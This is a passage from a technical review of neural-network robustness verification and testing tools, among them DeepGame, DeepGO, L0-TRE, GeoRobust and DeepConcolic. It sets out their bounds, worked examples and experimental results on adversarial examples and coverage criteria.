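where $\lambda_t$ is the feature chosen in round $t$, $m_t$ is the change made within it, and $\alpha'$ is the adversarial example at the end.

The maximum safe radius and feature robustness are both values of the same game. The roles differ slightly from those in the earlier paper, because the pixel player now always tries to keep the distance small, while the feature player can either help or oppose it. If the feature player helps, both players minimise the distance, which is the same as one minimisation over all possible changes, and the result is the maximum safe radius. If the feature player competes, the result is feature robustness.

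Suppose an image has two pixels, $a$ and $b$, whose values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Both start at 0, and each pixel is a feature. The correct class leads its rival by $0.95 - 2a - b$, and the network gives the wrong answer when the lead is negative. Players change values in steps of 0.1, and the distance is the sum of the changes. A cooperative feature player picks $a$ every time. After five steps $a$ is 0.5 and the lead is −0.05, so the game's value is 0.5. A competitive feature player picks $b$ every time, and the pixel player needs ten steps to bring the lead down to −0.05, so the value is 1.0.

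An attacker who can perturb the image by up to 0.7 will therefore succeed if free to change $a$ and fail if confined to $b$. Feature robustness helps identify which parts of an image the network is sensitive to, but it offers no protection against an attacker who can choose which features to change. The features need not come from SIFT. Huang notes in *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, slides on the method, that a uniform partition of the input is enough.

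### From infinitely many images to a grid

The game is limited to a grid of images, in which every value differs from the original by a multiple of $\tau$. As with DLV, the nearest adversarial example may lie between grid images, so Wu and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant to bound the resulting error.

Hold $b$ at 0 in the example and change only $a$. The lead at the grid points is then as follows.

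| Value of $a$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

Every point on the line is within 0.05 of a grid point. The Lipschitz constant of the lead is 2, so over that distance the lead can fall by at most 0.1. At each grid point up to 0.4 it is at least 0.15, and the answer is therefore right everywhere up to 0.45. The grid point at 0.5 is an adversarial example. So the safe radius is between 0.45 and 0.5. (Because this network is linear, a single division, 0.95/2, gives the exact radius of 0.475. Searching a grid is worthwhile for real networks, whose lead often falls much more slowly than the constant allows.)

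In general, let FMSR be the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid and $w$ the width of the grid. Then

$$\mathrm{FMSR} - \tfrac12 w \;\le\; \mathrm{MSR} \;\le\; \mathrm{FMSR},$$

provided that, at every correctly classified grid image in the search region, the lead is at least $\tfrac12 w$ times its Lipschitz constant. For an image with $n$ values, $w$ is $\tau$ if the distance is the largest change to any value, $\sqrt{n}\,\tau$ for straight-line distance, and $n\tau$ for the sum of the changes.

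These widths grow quickly. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so $\tfrac12 w$ is $14\tau$ for straight-line distance. Keeping the error below 0.1 requires steps of about 0.007, or 140 levels per pixel, which is not much coarser than the 256 levels of the digital image.

The condition on the lead also cannot be met close to a decision boundary. On a digit, the lead of each correctly classified grid image has to be large enough to guarantee the same class for every image within $14\tau$. Neighbouring grid images are only $\tau$ apart, so this is impossible if a neighbour is misclassified. The condition can therefore hold only in a region that ends before the nearest adversarial example. Within such a region it proves safety, and so gives a lower bound on the radius, but the two-sided error bound does not apply to any region where the search has already found an adversarial grid image.

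A similar theorem from Wicker and colleagues in 2017 had a worse problem, because its condition depends on the smallest difference in confidence between any two images in different classes. A continuous network has no positive minimum, since two images on either side of a boundary can be almost identical, so no grid is fine enough. They suggest estimating the difference from the training and test images, which would give a positive number but no guarantee. The 2018 version avoids this by using the lead at each grid image instead.

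The method also depends on a tight Lipschitz constant. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) compares ways of computing one on small fully connected networks. For a network of depth 8, with 32 neurons per layer, the crudest method gave 180.87 and the best gave 30.32. A constant six times too high requires a grid six times finer in every dimension, which means 36 times as many grid images for two pixels and about 60 million times as many for ten.

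### Closing in from above and below

DeepGame uses Monte Carlo tree search to find adversarial examples. The distance to the closest one found so far is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, so the bound falls whenever the search finds a closer one. For feature robustness, the program needs an adversarial example for each choice the feature player might make, and the bound is the largest of their distances.

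DeepGame computes a lower bound on the safe radius with Admissible A\*, a version of a standard route-finding algorithm. It keeps a list of partly altered images. For each, it adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance left before the network's answer changes, and it always continues from the image with the lowest total. The estimate is "admissible", meaning never too high, so the lowest total cannot exceed the distance to the nearest adversarial grid image. This total rises as the search continues. Subtracting half the grid width gives a bound that also covers images between the grid points.

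For feature robustness, the lower bound comes from Alpha-Beta Pruning, which chess programs use to skip moves that cannot change the result. In the two-pixel example, suppose the program has found that picking $b$ gives a competitive feature player a value of 1.0. This is a lower bound because the player can always pick $b$. If the program then examines $a$ and finds an adversarial example at 0.5, it can stop examining $a$, because this player would never choose it.

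The lower bounds are much harder to improve. To raise one, the program must rule out every grid image up to a certain distance. A digit has 1,568 grid images one step away (each pixel can go up or down), about 1.2 million two steps away and more than 640 million three steps away.

Wu and colleagues computed both bounds for an MNIST digit. The upper bound fell to 2.84, which is about how far an image moves in straight-line distance when eight pixels switch from black to white. The lower bound rose to 0.012, about how far it moves when one pixel changes by three of its 256 levels. So the program proved that the digit was safe against changes of the smaller size and found an adversarial example at about the larger one. The bounds differ by a factor of nearly 240, and the true radius could lie anywhere between them. The abstract of Kwiatkowska's 2018 lecture, *Safety Verification for Deep Neural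 Networks with Provable Guarantees*, refers to "asymptotic convergence guarantees", which means that the bounds would eventually meet, given unlimited time and a fine enough grid.

Some later evidence suggests that lower bounds from Lipschitz constants can be much too cautious. *LEVIS* (2024) compares the exact safe radius of a network for electrical power flows with one derived from a Lipschitz constant, and the exact radius was two to ten times larger, depending on the distance measure. That network is very different from an image classifier, and even a factor of ten would explain only part of the gap between DeepGame's bounds. Still, DeepGame is unusual in giving both an upper and a lower bound. Most sound verifiers give only a lower bound on the safe radius, as *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out, so a user who gets a small value can't tell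 whether the network is fragile or the bound is loose.

### DeepGame as an attack

DeepGame did better when it only had to find adversarial examples. Huang's slides compare it with five other programs by the number of values changed. SafeCV is the program from the 2017 paper, and L0-TRE is another method from the Oxford and Liverpool groups.

| Program | MNIST, values changed | MNIST, seconds | CIFAR-10, values changed | CIFAR-10, seconds |
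|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| CW | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

DeepGame made the smallest changes on the digits. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE made slightly smaller changes than DeepGame and was about 20 times faster. The differences between the best methods are small compared with the variation between images. On the digits, the standard deviation was 2.48 for DeepGame and 4.91 for CW.

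The guarantee does not cover these runs, because Wu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1, making each step as large as a pixel's whole range, and used a version of A\* whose estimates may be too high. Neither choice matters for an attack, which only has to find an adversarial example, but it means that the few seconds in the table don't measure how long DeepGame takes to produce a proof.

### What is random in the game

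Wicker and colleagues call their game stochastic, which in probabilistic model checking usually means that chance decides some of the moves. In their game, this happens only if the pixel player is nature. Otherwise, each choice of feature and pixels leads to exactly one new image, and the network always produces the same output for that image. The definition does allow players to choose their moves at random, but Wicker and colleagues prove that the feature player can do just as well with a fixed rule that depends only on the current image.

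Monte Carlo tree search plays out simulated games at random, so two runs may find different adversarial examples and reach different upper bounds. Each bound is still certain, because an actual adversarial example lies at that distance. Admissible A\* and Alpha-Beta Pruning do not use random numbers. DeepGame's guarantee is therefore a pair of non-probabilistic bounds on a distance, valid if the Lipschitz constant and the grid are right.

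### Video and text

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019), a paper for the computer vision conference CVPR 2020, adapts the game to networks that recognise actions in short clips. The features are optical flows, which describe how each part of the picture appears to move from one frame to the next. One player picks a flow and the other changes values in it. The players cooperate, so the result is a maximum safe radius measured in changes to the motion. A gradient-based search replaces Monte Carlo tree search for computing the upper bound, and Admissible A\* again computes the lower bound.

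On a clip of a hammer thrower, the upper bound was 5,670.31 after 20 iterations, about 107 times the lower bound of 52.95 reached after 1,000. At the upper bound, the network was 99.86% confident that the clip showed front crawl. Preparing the gradient search took about half an hour per frame. Iterations of A\* took minutes at first, but later updates of the lower bound could take hours. The lower bound is also not fully justified. The Lipschitz condition concerns distances between videos, while the grid consists of flows, and the relation between the two depends on the algorithm that extracts the flows. Wu and Kwiatkowska mention this dependence but do not work it out.

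Text required a bigger change because a word cannot move by a small step. However, a language network first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and distances between embeddings are meaningful. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, kept Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bound, with words as the features and replacement words as the moves. A filter removes ungrammatical replacements. In one film review, "this is art paying homage to art", replacing "art" with "graffiti" changed the network's classification from positive to negative.

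For the lower bound, La Malfa and colleagues replaced Lipschitz constants and A\* with two existing bound propagation tools, CNN-Cert and POPQORN. The gap between the lower and upper bounds remained wide. The figures below are for replacing a single word, averaged over 100 texts and given as a fraction of the largest possible distance between embeddings. All use the same 50-dimensional GloVe embedding.

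| Texts | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 0.018 | 0.951 |
| AG News, news items | 0.005 | 0.898 |
| SST, film review sentences | 0.007 | 0.646 |
| NEWS, short news items | 0.001 | 0.679 |

Part of this gap would remain even with perfect algorithms. The lower bound has to cover every point in the embedding space, including points that correspond to no word, while the upper bound comes only from real and grammatical replacements. When the search found no replacement that changed the network's answer, La Malfa and colleagues recorded the largest possible distance as the upper bound, which raises the average. The lower bounds were much better for small embeddings. On SST, in an embedding trained together with the classifier, they averaged 0.278 with 5 numbers per word and 0.002 with 100. With 10 numbers per word, the lower bound for some words in IMDB reviews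 exceeded the largest possible distance, which proves that replacing any one of those words alone cannot change the network's answer.

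## DeepGO and its successors: bounding outputs by Lipschitz optimisation

DeepGO computes the lowest and highest values of a network's output over a region of inputs. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska presented it in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in 2018. Like DeepGame, it needs only the network's outputs and a Lipschitz constant. DeepGO uses each output to decide where to query the network next, whereas DeepGame searches a fixed grid of images.

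The region is a box, in which some inputs vary between limits and the rest stay fixed. The user chooses a continuous function of the outputs, and DeepGO finds its minimum and maximum over the box to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. If the function is the network's confidence in one class, the minimum shows how far that confidence can fall. If it is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, a minimum above zero proves that the network gives the right answer throughout the box.

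### The search with one input

Suppose only one pixel can change, its value $x$ varying between 0 and 1, and the lead of the correct class is $w(x) = 0.2 + |x - 0.7|$. DeepGO is not given this formula, but it can evaluate $w$ at any point in the range and has a valid Lipschitz constant, $K = 2$.

It starts with the two ends, where $w(0) = 0.9$ and $w(1) = 0.5$. Moving inwards from either end, $w$ can fall by at most 2 per unit. The two lines of steepest possible descent meet at $x = 0.6$, at a height of −0.3, so $w$ cannot be lower than −0.3 anywhere. For any two neighbouring query points $a < b$, the lines meet at position $x^*$ and height $z$, where

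$$x^* = \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{w(b)-w(a)}{2K}, \qquad z = \frac{w(a)+w(b)}{2} - \frac{K(b-a)}{2}.$$

DeepGO queries the network at the meeting point, because that is where $w$ could be lowest. This splits the interval in two, and each part has its own meeting point. The lines form a sawtooth curve that lies below $w$, and DeepGO always queries next at the curve's lowest point.

| Query at $x$ | $w(x)$ | Lower bound on the minimum | Upper bound on the minimum |
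|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The upper bound is the lowest value found so far. After five queries the lead must be at least 0.125, so changing this pixel alone cannot change the answer. (The true minimum is 0.2, at $x = 0.7$.) The search can continue until the two bounds are within $\epsilon$ of each other.

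### Several inputs and the cost

For two pixels, DeepGO nests one search inside another:

$$\min_{x_1, x_2} w(x_1, x_2) = \min_{x_1} \phi(x_1), \qquad \text{where } \phi(x_1) = \min_{x_2} w(x_1, x_2).$$

The function $\phi$ has a single input and the same Lipschitz constant as $w$, so the sawtooth search works on it too. But for each value of $\phi$, DeepGO has to run a complete inner search over $x_2$. A third pixel adds a third level of search. The inner searches return slightly inexact values, but Ruan and colleagues prove that the total error grows only linearly with the number of levels.

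The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels. If each one-dimensional search takes ten queries, two pixels need 100, eight need 100 million and all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit need $10^{784}$. DeepGO can save some queries by keeping many of these searches open and continuing the most promising, but the worst case is still exponential.

The size of the network matters much less. It determines how long each query takes, but a query is just one run of the network. DeepGO doesn't have to consider separate cases for each neuron, whereas exact verifiers do. Size also has an indirect effect, because the Lipschitz constants that one can compute for deep networks tend to be high, and a higher constant means more queries.

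Ruan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs that change. Anyone can check a proposed worst-case input by running the network on it, but no known algorithm can always find one in less than exponential time. The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Ruan and colleagues construct a small ReLU network with one input per variable, whose output can fall below zero only if such a choice exists. A fast way to find the minimum would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

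The running time of exact verifiers such as Reluplex grows exponentially with the number of hidden neurons rather than inputs. Ruan and colleagues count this as an advantage for DeepGO, since networks usually have far more neurons than inputs. The advantage holds if only a few inputs change. But an ImageNet photograph typically has about 150,000 values, and a nested search over all of them is infeasible, whereas bound propagation can let every pixel vary at once.

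### Experiments with DeepGO

Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Reluplex and SHERLOCK, which combines local search with a solver for linear constraints. The task was to find the output range of six networks, each with two inputs and one output.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
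| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO was 36 times faster than SHERLOCK on average, even though DeepGO ran on a laptop and the times for the other two programs, taken from the SHERLOCK paper, were measured on a 23-core workstation. However, the task favoured DeepGO because two inputs are close to the best case for a nested search. The table does not show how DeepGO would perform with twenty.

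Ruan and colleagues then trained seven image classifiers, with 5 to 19 layers, on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They picked four patches of eight pixels by hand and let each pixel in a patch take any value from black to white. For one image of a 0, changing a patch could lower the shallowest network's confidence from 99.95% to 74.36% at worst, so its classification stayed the same. For an image of a 9, the deepest network's confidence could fall to 1.8%, while another network's never fell below 94.2% on the same patch. None of the seven networks was safe on every image and patch.

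### When the constant is an estimate

All these bounds depend on $K$. If it is too low, the sawtooth can rise above $w$, and the lower bound is then wrong.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers, computed from its weights, gives a valid constant $K$ for the whole network. Ruan and colleagues show how to compute the constants for sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and softmax layers, which many exact verifiers could not handle. The product is often much too high, which makes the search slow, so DeepGO can instead estimate $K$ as it runs by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring query points by a safety factor greater than 1.

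Ruan and colleagues argue that the search still converges when it uses an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, because the estimate eventually exceeds the true value. Their argument assumes that the query points end up filling the whole interval. But the search is fast because it leaves most of the interval unexplored, and it stops after a finite number of queries.

In the one-pixel example, the steepest slope between neighbouring query points is 1, so a safety factor of 2 gives the correct constant, $K = 2$. Suppose $w$ also dipped to −0.1 between $x = 0.19$ and $x = 0.21$. The same five queries would miss the dip and give the same estimate of $K$, so the program would still report a lead of at least 0.125.

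Ruan and colleagues state on DeepGO's code page that they set the Lipschitz constant in advance for the comparison with Reluplex and SHERLOCK, but estimated it during the search for the MNIST experiment. The "safe" verdicts on MNIST digits are therefore not proofs.

*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* introduces DeepAgn, a program that extends DeepGO to recurrent networks, which process sequences. DeepAgn uses the same kind of estimate of the Lipschitz constant $K$, and its developers tested what happens when $K$ is wrong. The program returned an incorrect safe radius with $K = 0.1$ and the exact radius with values of 1 or more, though higher values took longer. They also confirmed that the running time grows exponentially with the number of pixels. On an audio classifier, they let seven of a clip's 8,000 values change and found a safe radius of 0.1591.

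### L0-TRE: how many pixels must change

L0-TRE computes bounds on the number of pixels an attacker must change, if each changed pixel can take any value. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines a network's global robustness as the average of this number over a set of test images. A version of the paper appeared at IJCAI in 2019.

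The program first changes one pixel at a time, trying several values for each and recording how far the network's confidence in its original answer falls. If the most damaging change leaves the answer the same, the program concludes that no single pixel can change it. To get an upper bound, it adds the most damaging changes one by one until the answer changes, then undoes any unnecessary ones. It then repeats all this with pairs of pixels, triples, and so on.

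L0-TRE is fast because it runs all these variants through the network in large batches on a graphics processor. For a set of 5,300 digits, again shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, the single-pixel round took less than 0.1 seconds per image. It gave a global robustness estimate of 1.97 pixels, which rose to 2.1 after the round on triples. Later rounds take much more computation, since a full-size digit has about 80 million triples of pixels. On one ImageNet photograph, the single-pixel round was enough to determine the answer for AlexNet, an early image classifier, which was two pixels. For the more robust VGG-16, it gave an estimate of 15 pixels.

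The lower bounds are less reliable than the upper ones, which come from actual adversarial examples. In the digit experiments, L0-TRE tried only four values per pixel. Ruan and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant to bound how much worse the values in between could be, but the procedure they describe for the lower bound doesn't account for this difference.

The procedure also checks only the change that lowers the confidence most, which is not always the one most likely to cause a wrong answer. Suppose one change lowers the confidence to 45% and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes, while another lowers it to 48% and gives one other class 52%. Only the second change produces a wrong answer, but L0-TRE would check the first.

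### GeoRobust: rotations, shifts and scalings

A nested search over all the pixels of a photograph is impossible, but some changes to a whole photograph have only a few parameters. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider rotation, scaling, and horizontal and vertical shifts, which together have four parameters however many pixels the photograph has.

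Their program, GeoRobust, adapts DIRECT, a 1993 optimisation algorithm that does not need a Lipschitz constant. DIRECT queries the centre of a box of parameter values, cuts the box into thirds and queries the new centres. If the constant were known, the best box to divide next would be the one that could contain the lowest value. DIRECT instead divides every box that would be the best choice for some value of the constant. These include large boxes, where the function could fall far below its value at the centre, and small boxes with very low values at the centre. GeoRobust selects extra boxes because a graphics processor can run many queries at once.

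The algorithm eventually divides every box, so it converges to the worst transformation. After $T$ iterations with $n$ parameters, the error is less than $K(T+1)^{-1/n}$. With four parameters, halving this bound takes about 16 times as many iterations.

The search works without $K$, but a proof of robustness needs it. GeoRobust takes the lowest lead found so far and subtracts the product of the steepest observed slope and a measure of the box's size. If the result is positive, Wang and colleagues count the image as verified. They call this lower bound an estimate, and it can be wrong if the network has a steeper slope elsewhere or the worst transformation is in another box.

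With a single parameter, the estimates seem accurate. GeoRobust verified 98.2% of MNIST images for rotations of up to 50 degrees and 66.4% of CIFAR-10 images for up to 30 degrees. A fine grid search gave the same figures. TSS, a rival method based on adding random noise, certified 97.4% and 63.6%. GeoRobust took 2.4 seconds per ImageNet photograph for one parameter and 4.5 seconds for all four, while TSS needed about 20 minutes for one parameter.

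Wang and colleagues also tested 18 ImageNet classifiers on combinations of rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scalings of up to 10%. Four of the classifiers are shown below.

| Classifier | Parameters | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy under the worst transformation found | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large BEiT | 230 million | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |
| ResNet101 | 45 million | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
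| Swin | 88 million | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| ResNet34 | 22 million | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |

Larger networks tended to be more robust, with exceptions such as Swin. The last two columns differ by the share of images on which GeoRobust found no failure but could not verify robustness. For Swin, this was more than a fifth of all images.

### Constants from calculation

Neural network controllers, which steer machines, suit this kind of search because their only inputs are a few measurements. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, prove that the controller and machine together have a Lipschitz constant. Instead of using the constant from their proof, which grows exponentially with time, their program, DeepNNC, estimates a separate one for each part of the input range. On average, it was between 37 and 768 times faster than three earlier tools.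 Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, address similar problems using a guaranteed bound on the constant rather than an estimate. They compute the bound by convex optimisation, then split the region until the result is precise enough.

The Lipschitz constant is easier to calculate for an image transformation than for a network. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) study how a picture of a flat object, such as a traffic sign or a runway, changes when the camera moves. They have an exact formula for each pixel's value as the camera turns, so they can find its steepest slope by calculus. A Lipschitz search then gives guaranteed bounds on every pixel, and the exact verifier VENUS checks the network on all images within those bounds.

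For sideways turns of up to 5 degrees, Durand and colleagues could certify only 25% of MNIST images, 7% of CIFAR-10 images and no traffic signs. The exact verifier also brings back the dependence on network size that DeepGO avoids, and many traffic-sign runs reached the time limit. A classifier that tells pilots whether the runway is visible was certified on only 16% of images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres and on 1% for rotations of up to one degree.

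## DeepConcolic and testRNN: coverage criteria and test generation

In 2018 researchers from both groups also began to adapt software testing to neural networks. A tester runs a program on selected inputs and checks the answers. One failed test proves that the program has a fault, but a program that passes every test may still fail on an input that nobody tried. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020), which applies the Oxford and Liverpool tool DeepConcolic to a tracking system, likewise states that testing raises confidence in a network but does not guarantee that it is correct.

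The UK Ministry of Defence paid for part of the work on testing. Three researchers at its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), James Sharp, Matthew Hill and Rob Ashmore, co-wrote the journal article on the main criteria, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, with Sun, Huang and others. The aim was to produce evidence for safety cases, which are documents arguing that a system is safe enough to use.

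### Coverage in ordinary software

A coverage criterion helps testers judge whether they have tested enough. It lists things that the tests must exercise, and coverage is the percentage of the list that they do exercise. The simplest criterion, statement coverage, requires every line of the program to run at least once. A line that has never run could contain any mistake, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is weaker evidence that the program is correct, since a line can work on one input and fail on another.

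DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, uses a stricter criterion for the most critical programs, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a point where the program chooses between two branches, and its conditions are the true-or-false statements that determine the choice. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a decision that is true when ($a > 3$ or $b = 0$) and $c \neq 4$.

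| Test | $a > 3$ | $b = 0$ | $c \neq 4$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, and the decision changes. Tests 3 and 4 do the same for the second condition, and tests 1 and 4 for the third. Four of the eight combinations of truth values are therefore enough. With 20 conditions, MC/DC requires at least 21 tests out of about a million combinations.

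Statement coverage is almost useless for a neural network. The slides *testing DNN* show a ReLU network as an ordinary program, with a loop that adds up weighted inputs and an "if" that keeps the sum when it is positive. Almost any input runs every line, because what the network has learned is in its weights, not its code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. The full MNIST test set of 10,000 images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three digit classifiers.

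### MC/DC for pairs of neurons

Neuron coverage ignores how neurons affect one another. Sun and colleagues instead treat each neuron as a decision whose conditions are the neurons in the layer before. A neuron's sign is plus if its weighted sum is zero or more, and minus otherwise. Let $h_i$ be the sums in one layer and $g_j$ those in the next. Two inputs $x$ and $x'$ achieve sign-sign coverage (SS coverage) of the pair $(h_i, g_j)$ if $h_i$ changes sign between them, every other neuron in its layer keeps its sign, and $g_j$ changes sign.

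Their example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each:

$$h_1 = 4x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = -2x_2, \qquad h_3 = -x_1 + x_2,$$

$$g_1 = 2z_1 - 7z_2 + z_3, \qquad g_2 = 3z_1 + 6z_2 - 5z_3, \qquad g_3 = -z_1 + 4z_2 + 9z_3,$$

where $z_i$ is the ReLU output for $h_i$. The two test inputs give these values.

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $g_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
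| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |
| Sign | changes | same | same | changes |

The two inputs therefore cover the pair $(h_1, g_1)$. They don't show that the condition neuron affects the decision neuron independently, although Sun and colleagues take the coverage as evidence that it does. If $h_1$ alone had changed, $z_1$ would have fallen from 0.4 to 0 and $g_1$ from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as plus. $g_1$ becomes negative because $h_2$ increases from 0 to 2, which contributes $-7 \cdot 2 = -14$. The criterion treats $h_2$ as unchanged because its sign is the same. This can't happen in the original MC/DC, because a condition there is either true or false and has no size that could vary.

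Three further criteria replace one or both of the sign changes with a large change in value. Value-sign (VS) coverage, for example, handles input pairs such as (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1), where no first-layer neuron changes sign but $g_3$ falls from 8 to −0.5.

SS coverage is stricter than neuron coverage, because tests that cover every pair give each decision neuron both signs, so each is active in at least one test. SS coverage also requires much more work. The largest of the ten digit classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested has 378 hidden neurons but nearly 23,000 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers. They found that restricting the criterion to each neuron's ten strongest incoming connections gave similar results.

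All ten classifiers were at least 97% accurate. In the table, an adversarial pair is two test inputs that are close together but get different labels.

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron | Coverage reached | Share of adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | changes sign | changes sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Value-sign | changes value | changes sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
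| Sign-value | changes sign | changes value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Value-value | changes value | changes value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

The value-sign and value-value figures are somewhat generous, because Sun and colleagues did not specify how much the condition neuron's value had to change. They also tested VGG16, the large photograph classifier on which DLV had run, using groups of neurons instead of single ones and a faster, gradient-based search. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial, including one in which the network classified a traffic light as a lipstick.

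### The concolic loop

A coverage criterion defines what the tests must achieve but not how to find them. Randomly changing existing inputs is fast but may never activate a particular neuron. Solving equations for the whole network is exact but, as with exact verifiers, far too slow for large networks. Concolic testing, an established technique for ordinary software, combines the two approaches. It alternates between running the program on a *conc*rete input and using symb*olic* reasoning to find a new input that will make the program behave differently.

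Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted this technique to neural networks and presented it at ASE, a software engineering conference. Kwiatkowska, Huang, Ruan and Kroening are the other authors, and the program is DeepConcolic. It starts with as little as one input and repeats the following steps:

1. Run the network on all the tests so far and list the requirements that none of them meets.
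2. Choose the unmet requirement that some existing test comes closest to meeting.
3. Solve for a new input, as near as possible to that test, that meets the requirement.
4. Keep the new input if it is within a set distance of an image whose label is known.

When the loop ends, DeepConcolic compares the network's classification of each test input with the label of the nearest known image. If the two differ, the input is an adversarial example.

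For example, suppose the only neuron coverage test for the small network above is (0.1, 0). Two of the six neurons are inactive, with $h_3 = -0.1$ and $g_3 = -0.4$. DeepConcolic tries to activate $h_3$ first because its value is closer to zero. (The program also corrects for layers whose values are typically larger.) If distance means the largest change to any one input value, the nearest input at which $h_3 = -x_1 + x_2$ is not negative is (0.05, 0.05).

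At this new input, $g_3$ is −0.25, which is closer to zero than before, so the next step starts there. DeepConcolic requires the neurons in the first layer to keep their signs, which makes $g_3$ equal to $-13x_1 + 8x_2$. A linear constraint solver finds that the nearest input at which $g_3$ is not negative is about (0.038, 0.062). Together, three tests now activate all six neurons.

Fixing the signs makes each step fast. On the digit classifiers in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, a single solver call took less than a second. But the solver can fail even when the requirement is achievable, because a different combination of signs in the earlier layers might have worked. DeepConcolic then starts again from another test and eventually stops if it keeps failing, so less than full coverage does not prove that the remaining neurons are impossible to activate. If distance means the number of changed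 pixels, linear constraints cannot express it, and DeepConcolic uses the slower search from L0-TRE instead.

### What DeepConcolic covers and finds

DeepConcolic accepts any criterion that the user can write in a simple logical language. Sun and colleagues tried neuron coverage, SS coverage, neuron boundary coverage and a criterion based on Lipschitz constants. Neuron boundary coverage requires tests that push each neuron's value above a chosen upper limit and below a chosen lower one. For a proposed Lipschitz constant $c$ and a small region, the test is a pair of inputs whose outputs differ by more than $c$ times the distance between the inputs. Such a pair proves that $c$ is too low.

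They compared neuron coverage with that of DeepXplore, which looks for inputs on which several networks disagree and has three modes for altering images.

| Images | DeepConcolic, small changes to many pixels | DeepConcolic, changes to few pixels | DeepXplore, three modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.6% | 95.9% | 80.8–82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 98.6% | 77.6–83.3% |

DeepConcolic covered more and needed only one network, but DeepXplore finished in seconds, while the limit for DeepConcolic was 12 hours.

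The share of tests that were adversarial varied widely. The figures below are for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% |
| SS coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% |

In some of these adversarial examples, no pixel differed from the original by more than one of its 256 levels, the smallest change possible. For SS and boundary coverage, Sun and colleagues tested only some of the neurons and started from 1,000 images, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the stricter SS criterion did not produce a higher share of failures than neuron coverage on either set of images.

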